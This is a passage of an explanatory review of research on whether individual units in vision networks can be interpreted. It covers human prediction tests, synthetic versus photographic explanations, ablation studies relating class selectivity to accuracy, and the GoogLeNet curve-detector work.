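GoogLeNet dates from 2014, so findings about it might not apply to later networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave two reasons to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret. In a network with more units, there is less need for one unit to represent several features, and networks trained on more images tend to make more human-like decisions.

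The researchers ran the two-photograph task on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. They drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people answered questions about each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs, people scored around 80% for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to about 85%, but people did not predict the units of more accurate networks any better. A unit's depth was strongly related to its score only in the two networks trained with CLIP's method.

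Synthetic images again helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers compared them. They left out the two vision transformers because they did not trust the existing method for making such images. Settings tuned for GoogLeNet had worked poorly on other networks, so the researchers adjusted the procedure separately for each unit until the synthetic images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph did. Weak activation therefore can't explain the poor results. Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs remained far better for both.

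Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested two of the networks on a harder version of the task. They asked about photographs that excited a unit more than 99% of the dataset did, rather than the most extreme ones, and made a matching change at the low end. People's accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell close to 50% when they were synthetic images. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in this one.

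The harder questions would be unfair if a unit did something different at its extreme than just below it. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single one that tapered off smoothly. What the unit responds to could still change gradually, but that would also be a problem for anyone who labels a unit from its top nine images. Interpreting a filter is supposed to let a person predict its activation on new images, and this result suggests that people can do so mainly for a small fraction of images at the extremes.

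### Replacing people with a similarity score

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could build a substitute for human tests.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, built an early program to choose between the two test photographs. It relies on LPIPS, which uses a trained network to measure how similar two images look. The program finds each test photograph's closest match among the nine most activating images, then picks the photograph with the better match. For ResNet-50, they compared its choices with those of the 2023 participants. Agreement reached an AUC of 0.71 in the early layers (chance is 0.5) and was weaker in later layers.

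Klindt and colleagues used a quicker score, the average similarity among a unit's five most activating images. They used it to search for combinations of units that are easier to interpret than single units, and found some in an early layer of a small-image ResNet-50. But visual similarity is an imperfect measure of shared meaning. A filter that detects the eyes of any animal could have a clear meaning even if its top five photographs look very different. And when a filter's top photographs are nearly identical, they may not show which part of them matters.

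Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published a fuller version in 2024, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. According to Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, this measure also uses perceptual similarity in place of human judgement, and its scores correlate with human results. It found that differences between networks come mostly from a minority of very hard-to-read units, which seem to result from superposition. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate automatic scores for how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and for whether they contain several distinct themes, and compares these scores with people's judgements.

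A measure that imitates the human task can be no better than that task. If people can choose the right photograph without understanding the unit, a program fitted to their choices will also score that unit as interpretable.

### Answering correctly by elimination

Colin and colleagues showed that people do take such a shortcut. They repeated the two-photograph task for units in a ResNet-50 and in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, but replaced the most activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so the score should have been 50%. People scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the transformer (51.3% to 55.9%, 1,840 trials), so neither result is likely to be chance.

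The likely explanation is that participants can answer by elimination. If the least activating photographs all show corn, and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, a participant can pick the other one without knowing what the unit detects. This would help explain why Borowski and colleagues' participants sometimes did well on filters that the researchers couldn't make sense of.

The size of the effect differs between networks, so raw scores are not a reliable way to compare them. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the control results leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order, though I wouldn't read much into this reversal.

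A 3-point difference is small in either direction, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had treated only differences of at least 10 points as large enough to matter in practice. The control matters more for interpreting the scores themselves. The ResNet-50's 83% is 33 points above guessing, which seems to reflect understanding, but about a third of that margin disappears when we compare the score with the control instead.

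Elimination could also have exaggerated the advantage of photographs over synthetic images, since a photograph of corn is easier to rule out than a strange synthetic image of what a filter responds to least. Borowski and colleagues' second experiment counts against this. In some conditions, people saw only the most activating images, so they couldn't use elimination, and they still did better with photographs.

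### Asking people where and what

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. In the "where" task, participants see one new photograph and click where they think the unit is active. In the "what" task, they describe in their own words what the unit represents and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In both tasks, they first see a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly excite the unit, and heatmaps showing which parts of those photographs excite it.

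Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features instead of filters to avoid single units that respond to several unrelated things. To choose the features, they trained a simple classifier on top of each model, took one photograph from each of 559 groups of ImageNet classes, and picked the three features that contributed most to the prediction for that photograph. They calculated a feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the class score changes with that activation. The selection gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

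This selection makes the study a more direct test than the earlier ones of whether important units are readable. However, Colin and colleagues tested no unimportant features for comparison. They also excluded features active on more than 10% of image patches, and some of those features may be both important and hard to read.

They scored each click by the heat at that spot. If p is the share of pixels with less heat than the clicked one, and m is the same share for a pixel of average heat, the score is

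A click below average heat scores 0.5 × p / m, and a click above it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m).

Suppose the heat is concentrated in a small area, so that 80% of pixels are below average. A click at p = 0.95 then scores 0.875, and a click at p = 0.4 scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.35. At the same p, the scale therefore gives lower scores to features that are active in a small area.

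The descriptions were scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility measures how well a description matches crops from the nine photographs, according to CLIP. A description of an unrelated feature scores about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

The study covered six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images without class labels and are the basis for many tasks. The results come from about 13,400 answers by the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

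| Model | Type | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

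All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of understanding. The size of the gap depends partly on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. DINOv2 and SigLIP were still clearly behind ViT-B.

They also report that interpretability doesn't correlate with performance on standard tasks, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classifying ImageNet, and between −0.54 and −0.77 for dividing an image into labelled regions. None was statistically significant, but all were negative, so the data can't rule out that more capable models are somewhat harder to interpret. The results do show that the more capable models weren't easier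 to interpret, which the 2023 study also found.

All three measures correlated with how concentrated a model's features were in small areas of the image, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. This makes sense, because a small active area gives people something definite to point at and name. But in the 2023 data, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people could predict it. Both results could be right, since the first compares averages for whole models and the second compares single units, but six averages are too few to settle the matter.

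### Feeling sure of a reading

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model. Of the six models, DINOv2 had the features people were most confident about on average, yet it came last in both the "where" task and agreement. Across the models, confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Colin and colleagues also give examples of individual features that people named confidently but wrongly.

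The 2023 data suggest that whether confidence is a guide to accuracy depends on what people are looking at. Participants' more confident answers were more often correct for almost all of the networks when their references were photographs, but for at most two networks when the references were synthetic images. So a researcher who feels certain of what a synthetic image means has little reason to trust that feeling. This is relevant to the published interpretations of critical filters, which Ghorbani and Zou judged for themselves.

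### When synthetic images add something to photographs

People can predict which photographs will strongly activate a filter better from example photographs than from synthetic images. In every direct comparison in the two-photograph task, both experts and beginners did better with photographs, across network designs spanning eight years. Synthetic images are much more helpful than no images, but a researcher who can run a network usually also has photographs to run through it.

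The evidence is less one-sided on how well synthetic images help separate a cause from the things that accompany it. In the occlusion task, synthetic images did as well as photographs, and replacing four of the nine photographs with synthetic images made no difference. None of these experiments measured what a synthetic image adds to a full set of photographs. Colin and colleagues always showed both together, so their results don't show the effect of either one alone.

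Synthetic images may still be useful as a source of hypotheses. In the hamster example, a synthetic image that shows only bars would give the researcher a reason to try an empty cage, even if an online participant couldn't have guessed the answer from that image. Synthetic images may also reveal responses to patterns that the dataset doesn't contain, which no experiment with photographs as test images could detect.

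Nearly all direct comparisons of synthetic images with photographs used the 2017 method by Olah and colleagues or an adaptation of it. Newer methods such as VITAL may do better, but Görgün and colleagues did not test its images against photographs. A fair test would show one group nine photographs and another group the same nine plus a synthetic image, then ask both about photographs with middling activations. It would also need a third group with no reference images, so that we could subtract what people get right by making good guesses.

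## Whether the filters that matter most are the interpretable ones

Ghorbani and Zou published readable pictures of some critical filters, but none of ordinary filters for comparison. Other researchers have compared contribution with interpretability across many units, usually by silencing units one at a time and checking whether losing the more interpretable ones does more damage. Their results disagree, largely because they measured damage in different ways.

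### Selective units and overall damage

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether class-selective units matter more than others. They used three networks: a fully connected one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set each unit's output to zero and recorded the rise in test loss, an error measure based on how much probability the network gives to the right class.

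In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was 0.095, which is almost no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective filters tended to do less damage. In the ResNet-50, silencing selective filters did no more damage than silencing unselective ones. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for a unit that carries information about several classes.

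The correlation of −0.428 combines filters from all layers. Selectivity rose with depth in this network, and silencing early filters did more damage than silencing late ones. Those two trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and the later layers showed no correlation between a filter's selectivity and its importance.

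Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or using activation maximisation on single units, may mislead researchers. But they pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. The hypothetical stripe detector in the last section had a class selectivity of only 0.25, although "stripes" described it perfectly. A weak link between a filter's class selectivity and the damage caused by removing it therefore doesn't show that filters with a clear meaning are unimportant.

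They had a broader reason to doubt the importance of single units. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster when units were silenced than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also lost less accuracy when filters were silenced than the five that did worst. Heavy dependence on individual filters may therefore be a sign of a worse network.

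Removing selective filters might do little damage because other filters can take over their work. To investigate this, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, used activation maximisation to make a synthetic image for each filter. They ran each image through the network and calculated the share of filters in the same layer that responded more strongly than the target filter. In the early layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, this share was higher for more selective filters, which suggests that they are easier to replace. The relationship weakened with depth, and a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet showed no such correlation.

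This is a rough test, because filters differ in their usual activation ranges. Suppose one filter's activation never exceeds 3 and another's often reaches 20. If the second filter's activation is 4 in response to the first one's synthetic image, it counts as a possible substitute, although 4 is a weak response for it. Chen and colleagues also didn't silence filters to check whether the apparent substitutes could replace them.

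### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network depends on, but the same network might have learned to work without selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α pushes selectivity down during training and a positive α pushes it up. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

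In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When selectivity fell further, to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Increasing selectivity in the ResNet-18 lowered accuracy at every setting tested, to only about 25% at an α of 5.

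The penalty could move class information from single filters into combinations of filters. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations. The penalty generally reduced the selectivity of these combinations too, but in the last two convolutional layers they were about as selective as they were without the penalty. It may have spread class information over several filters there without removing it.

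The experiment shows that a network can do well without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. The kind of selectivity also matters, because a filter can be tuned to edges of one orientation without favouring any class. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which silencing orientation-tuned filters did more damage than silencing less tuned ones.

Ordinary training produces many selective units, which is odd if networks don't need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ten ResNet-50s as they trained on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. Over the next few passes, it fell in the early and middle parts of the networks but stayed high in the last part.

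Researchers silenced a network's filters one after another at several points in training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the early and middle parts of the network, the random order did more damage throughout training. Removing the most selective filters first did more harm early in training than later, although this trend was less clear in one of the middle parts. In the last part of the network, removing the most selective filters first did more damage than the random order throughout training.

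Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the early and middle parts. Applying the penalty from the start of training clearly lowered final accuracy, but introducing it after the first pass made little difference. They conclude that the selective filters in these parts of a finished network are mostly left over from early training, when the network needed them.

Ranadive and colleagues' result for the last part of the network seems to conflict with that of Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship in later layers. One likely reason is that Morcos and colleagues silenced one filter at a time, so a filter with a duplicate would appear unimportant, while Ranadive and colleagues silenced many together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a similar contrast in 2018 work by Amjad and colleagues, in which selectivity appeared unhelpful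 when they silenced single units but mildly helpful when they silenced groups.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing selective units does little damage to overall accuracy. But the results were very different when they measured the damage to each class separately in AlexNet and ResNet-18.

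One filter in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places365 responds to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

Other filters showed the same pattern. Removing any single filter in the three convolutional layers plotted lowered overall accuracy by no more than 1 point, but for more than half of the filters in the last layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The per-class figures may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because they record only the worst-hit of 365 classes, and with 200 test images per class, some classes will do badly partly by chance.

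Zhou and colleagues ran a control experiment that helps with this problem. As in the 2017 Network Dissection experiment, they formed random mixtures of the filters' outputs. They then silenced one mixture and converted the result back into filter outputs.

For example, two filters with activations a and b can be mixed as (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If the first filter detects beds and has an activation of 4, and the second has an activation of 0, both mixtures are about 2.83. If we set the second mixture to zero and convert back, both filters have an activation of 2. Half of the bed signal survives, whereas silencing the bed filter itself would have removed all of it. In a layer with hundreds of filters, a random mixture usually contains only a little of each one.

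In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet-18, silencing a single filter reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than silencing a random mixture of filters. Both measurements take the worst of all classes, so chance alone can't easily explain the difference. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny. Information about particular classes is therefore more concentrated in single filters than in random mixtures, though a carefully chosen mixture might still matter more to a class than any single filter.

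The relationship between interpretability and damage also changed direction when Zhou and colleagues looked at single classes. Removing filters with high class selectivity did less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-hit class. Concept alignment showed the same pattern, but its link with damage to the worst-hit class was weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a filter aligned with a concept contributes to many classes. A bed detector, for instance, helps the network recognise bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels.

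They also trained an AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer. Silencing any one filter in that layer then reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class much less, and far fewer filters matched a named concept. Overall accuracy was 2 points lower. This suggests that a filter's importance to particular classes is connected to its interpretability in this layer.

Class recognition also depends on small groups of filters. Zhou and colleagues removed filters from AlexNet's last convolutional layer one after another, each time choosing the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five filters lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random filters made almost no difference.

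The ski-resort experiment on VGG-16 by Bau and colleagues fits this pattern. The network's accuracy fell from 81.4% with all filters to 64.0% without the top 4 of 512 and 53.5% without the top 20. These figures understate the damage, because a network that never answered "ski resort" would still score 50%. If the network rarely gives that answer for other scenes, it recognises about 63% of ski resorts with all filters, about 28% without the top 4 and about 7% without the top 20.

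Results for the other classes were similar. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 filters most important to a class reduced accuracy for that class to an average of 53.0%. Removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points on average. Bau and colleagues ranked the filters on training images and tested the removals on different images, so they did not choose filters for their effect on the test images.

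They then counted how many classes had each filter among their four most important. Filters important to more classes matched named concepts more closely, and those important to only one class or none tended to be less interpretable.

Adversarial attacks provide further evidence that these filters matter. In one example, an attack made the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. It weakened the responses of filters that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of filters that detect beds, people's heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the filters whose activations changed most were the ones important to the original class or to the false one. The attack method doesn't use Bau and colleagues' findings about which filters are important, or the names they gave the filters.

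### Accuracy when a unit is active

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They labelled each filter with up to ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, instead of just one concept. One filter's best single label was "bullring", with an overlap score of 0.05. A longer label that included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but excluded football fields, raised the score to 0.17. On average, the longer labels raised the score from 0.059 to 0.099.

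They then measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated each filter. The better a filter's label matched its activity, the more accurate the network tended to be, with a correlation of 0.31. Differences in interpretability therefore account for only about 10% of the variation in this accuracy.

Mu and Andreas did not silence the filters, so this correlation does not show whether the filters contribute to the network's accuracy. Suppose a filter detects bathrooms, and bathrooms are easy to recognise from many cues. The network will be accurate when the filter is active, even if the filter contributes nothing to its answers.

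The direction of the relationship also depends on the task. In a language network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units with the best explanations tended to respond to crude cues, such as the word "nobody", which often signals a contradiction in that dataset. These units were easy to describe because they followed simple rules, but those rules often give the wrong answer. A vision filter that relies on a background or a printed label could be equally easy to describe and unreliable for the same reason.

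Mu and Andreas also used the labels to choose image patches that should activate particular units, then pasted those patches into other images. They report that this changed the network's answers predictably. This is a causal test, unlike the correlation, but a pasted patch can affect many units at once.

| Study | Network | Measure of contribution | Measure of interpretability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
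| Morcos and colleagues | Fully connected, digits | Rise in loss after silencing one unit | Class selectivity | Rank correlation of 0.095 |
| Morcos and colleagues | 11-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Rise in loss after silencing one filter | Class selectivity | Rank correlation of −0.428, mostly from early layers |
| Leavitt and Morcos | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy after training with a selectivity penalty | Class selectivity | Accuracy rose by 2 points when selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 |
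| Ranadive and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Loss of accuracy after silencing many filters | Class selectivity | Selective filters mattered more than random ones only in the last part |
| Zhou and colleagues | AlexNet, Places365 | Loss of overall accuracy | Selectivity and concept alignment | More interpretable units did less damage |
| Zhou and colleagues | AlexNet, Places365 | Loss of accuracy on the worst-hit class | Selectivity and concept alignment | More interpretable units did more damage |
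| Bau and colleagues | VGG-16, Places365 | Number of classes with the filter in their top four | Concept alignment | Filters important to more classes were better aligned |
| Mu and Andreas | ResNet-18, Places365 | Accuracy when the filter is active (not causal) | Fit of a label with up to ten concepts | Correlation of 0.31 |

### Why two of the results seem to conflict

Zhou and colleagues found that removing units that match concepts poorly reduces overall accuracy more than removing units that match them well. Bau and colleagues found that filters important to many classes match concepts well. These findings seem to conflict, because we would expect a filter that is important to many classes to have a large effect on overall accuracy.

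But the two studies measured importance differently. Suppose silencing filter A lowers accuracy on every class by half a point, while silencing filter B lowers accuracy on eight classes by 10 points each and has no effect on the others. Filter A is more important to overall accuracy, which falls by 0.5 points when A is silenced and by only 0.22 when B is.

But A is unlikely to be among the four most important filters for any class, since removing other filters will usually lower that class's accuracy by more than half a point. B could be in the top four for all eight of its classes. The average filter in the VGG-16 is in the top four for about three classes, so Bau and colleagues would count B as important to many classes and A as important to none. If A responds to general contrast and B to beds, both findings can be true of the same network.

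Differences between layers may also contribute. Zhou and colleagues calculated their correlations over all of AlexNet's units, while Bau and colleagues looked at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Early filters tend to match named concepts less well, and Morcos and colleagues found that silencing them reduces accuracy more. Combining the layers could therefore make poorly aligned filters look more important than they are within any one layer. Researchers would need to calculate both measures for the same filters, layer by layer, to find out how much each explanation matters.

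Ghorbani and Zou's main ranking uses overall accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues found that units that were more interpretable reduced overall accuracy less when removed. The top 20 filters in Inception-v3 may still be interpretable. Removing any one filter from the AlexNet lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, so that network may not have contained any comparable filters. Shapley values, unlike the removal of single filters, also count what a filter contributes when other filters are missing. But the evidence that important filters are interpretable is much better for filters that matter to particular classes.

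### What pruning adds

If the least important parts of a network are also the hardest to interpret, removing them should make the network easier to understand. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned two ResNets and two vision transformers in stages, retraining after each one. They then made attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and scored how well the maps matched the outline of the labelled object.

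As pruning reduced accuracy, the map scores stayed level or rose in the ResNets but mostly fell in the transformers. A small amount of pruning improved both accuracy and the scores in the ResNets (15% of weights removed for ResNet-18 and about 26% for ResNet-50). These results bear only indirectly on filters, because an attribution map explains a single prediction and can become clearer without any filter becoming easier to interpret.

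Cassano and colleagues also summarise a study by von Rad and colleagues, who found no significant relationship between how heavily they pruned GoogLeNet and its score on a measure of mechanistic interpretability. This is evidence against the idea that removing unimportant parts makes a network more interpretable, though retraining after pruning can also change the remaining weights.

Abbasi and colleagues used pruning to compare filters and found that those selective for shape were more critical than those selective for colour. This pattern may not hold for every important filter, since one of Ghorbani and Zou's critical filters seemed to respond to how colourful an image is. The comparison also doesn't show whether shape filters are easier to interpret, because a filter can respond to a shape that has no simple name.

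### Whether a reading explains the contribution

A filter can be both important and interpretable without its meaning explaining its importance. If its meaning explains its importance, we should be able to use that meaning to predict which images the network will misclassify when we silence the filter. Leavitt and Morcos propose such a test in their paper on falsifiable research. If a unit detects curves and the network needs that information, silencing the unit should reduce accuracy on round objects, and silencing units that are more selective for curves should reduce it more.

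The waterfall filter in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet passes a simple version of this test. The photographs that activate it most show waterfalls, and silencing it reduced accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. Fountains and hot springs were also among the classes most affected. Someone who had seen only the photographs could probably have predicted that all three classes would be affected.

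Other cases are easier to explain afterwards than to predict. A filter in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet responds to shop signs on a white background, and silencing it made the network worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. All three often have lettering on them, but few people would have predicted that list. An interpretation of a filter can also identify the right classes without explaining how much accuracy falls for each. Silencing the bed filter hurt the recognition of youth hostels more than that of bedrooms, even though bedrooms almost always contain beds.

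Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a filter was silenced, using the filter's overlap with each named concept. They fitted it to filters from three AlexNets and tested it on 512 filters from two others. It chose the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the filters. Predictions based on class selectivity were right for 38.1%, or three fewer filters.

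This is far better than guessing, and it shows that the concepts a filter matches contain information about its contribution. But the prediction was wrong for about three filters in five. Some of these errors may be near misses, such as predicting "bedroom" for the bed filter when "youth hostel" lost the most accuracy.

Ghorbani and Zou's reading of one critical filter as "white against black" is much harder to test. Nearly every photograph contains light areas next to dark ones, so the reading doesn't predict that removing the filter will reduce accuracy for any particular class. An even loss of accuracy across all classes would fit the reading, but it would also fit "edges", "brightness" or almost any other basic visual property. The reading may be correct and still not explain why the network needs the filter.

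A researcher could make the reading easier to test by asking people to rate how strongly white areas stand out against black ones in each photograph, without showing them the filter's activations. If the reading explains the filter's contribution to accuracy, silencing the filter should reduce accuracy more on photographs with high ratings than on those with low ratings. High-contrast photographs might be unusually sensitive to silencing any filter, so this difference should also be larger than for other filters in the same layer.

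The ratings have to come from people or another program, because sorting the photographs by the filter's own activation would make the test too easy to pass. Mean ablation changes a filter's output most on images where its activation is far from average, so the network is likely to make more new errors on those images, whatever the filter detects.

The same approach can work within a single class for filters that matter to that class. If a filter helps the network recognise dumbbells because it detects people's arms, silencing it should reduce accuracy more on dumbbells in someone's hand than on dumbbells lying on the floor. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so a researcher would probably need to collect more. They could also photograph the same dumbbells with and without a person holding them, so that the arm is the main difference between the two sets.

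## How early layers differ from deep layers

Tests like these are easiest to run in a network's first layers. An early filter's receptive field is only a few pixels wide, so it can contain an edge, a change of colour or a small patch of texture, but not an arm or a dumbbell. Few ReLU steps separate the filter from the pixels, so researchers can trace how it works. In the first layer, a filter's weights can be displayed as an image of the patch that activates it most.

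Deep filters lack these advantages, but some are still readable. The filters for snow, beds and waterfalls, whose meanings best explain their effect on accuracy, all come from a network's last convolutional layer.

### The first five layers of GoogLeNet

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argue that most units in a vision network have a meaning people can understand, though sometimes only a combination of units does. Their main example is GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1. The same team sorted the 1,056 units in its first five layers into families:

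| Layer | Typical units respond to |
|---|---|
| First convolution | colour contrasts; edges at one exact position |
| Second convolution | edges whichever side is dark, with some freedom of position |
| Third convolution | lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| First Inception block | longer curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| Second Inception block | boundaries of objects, spirals, parted fur, crude small heads |

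A person can often follow how each layer builds on the one before. If the invented second-layer filter from the section on activation maximisation gave its two mirrored edge filters the same weight, it would respond equally to either kind of edge. Many filters in GoogLeNet's second layer work roughly like this. Similarly, one black-and-white detector is active when colour detectors are not, because nearly all its large weights are negative and connect it to them.

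Olah and colleagues describe some unexpected families of filters, including "high-low frequency detectors", which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These seem to help the network detect the edge of an object against a blurred background.

The catalogue is less reliable than the table makes it look, because the team created the families by hand, considered some of them only convenient groupings, and studied many units for only a few minutes each. By the fifth layer, many units had no simple description. Some seemed to be steps toward detecting a part of an animal but also responded to many other things.

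### How researchers checked the curve detectors

Ten units in the fifth layer have the best-tested interpretations of any filters in this network. Each responds to curves at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the units detect curves or only something that tends to accompany them.

Activation maximisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers set it to favour varied images. For one of the ten units, Cammarata then sorted over 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and patches with no curve. The patches with the highest activations were nearly all curves, and the imperfect curves mostly had lower activations.

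But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each case by its activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and made visualisations that showed faint curves in many of the patches Cammarata had labelled otherwise. I find this only partly convincing, because the visualisations emphasise whatever the unit's own weights emphasise, and those weights are arranged along a curve.

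In a cleaner test with drawn images, simple curves raised the unit's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing their colour made little difference. Angles activated it less, but its response grew as the researchers rounded them off. However, barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The description "curves at this orientation" therefore predicts which drawings will activate the unit, but not how strongly.

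The weights are also evidence that the ten units detect curves. According to Olah and colleagues, each unit draws mainly on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The strong positive weights from an earlier curve detector lie along the curve that the unit detects. Later layers combine the ten units into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a new network by hand, based on their understanding of GoogLeNet. Its units responded to drawn curves much as GoogLeNet's do across a range of radii and orientations. This is a far more demanding test of their understanding than fitting a label to photographs. But the replacement handled colours and textures poorly, so the explanation leaves out part of what the original units do. Putting the replacement into GoogLeNet and measuring the accuracy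 would show how much that part matters.

Cammarata and colleagues expected their study of ten curve-detecting filters in GoogLeNet to take a week, but it took months. They also say they understood the basics at first glance, which is encouraging for anyone who can spend only a few minutes on each filter. However, they chose these filters because curves are easy to draw and test, so other filters may be harder to understand. The evidence shows very well what the ten filters detect, but we would need to silence them to learn how much GoogLeNet's accuracy depends on them.

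### Objects, parts and mixtures in the deep layers

Deeper units tolerate much larger changes in the image. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to dogs' heads from any angle. Its synthetic image shows an impossible arrangement of dog parts, and the photographs that activate it confirm that it detects dogs' heads. Researchers could test it by rotating a three-dimensional model of a dog's head in small steps, as they did with the curves, but this takes more work, and nobody can draw every breed, pose and background.

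Choosing between descriptions of a unit also becomes harder in deeper layers. One GoogLeNet unit, in the layer after the ten curve detectors, looks like a messy detector of upward curves that also responds at two other angles. Photographs suggest it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues prefer the second description but concede that this is a judgement call. Other deep units seem to have no single description, such as the one mentioned earlier that responds to both cats and cars.

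Bau and colleagues counted the named concepts that matched at least one unit in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. Conv5_3 is the network's last convolutional layer, and conv5_1 is two layers earlier.

| Layer | Object classes | Object parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of object classes nearly doubles over two layers, while the number of parts falls slightly from its peak. This fits the idea that the network assembles objects from parts, but the counts alone can't confirm it.

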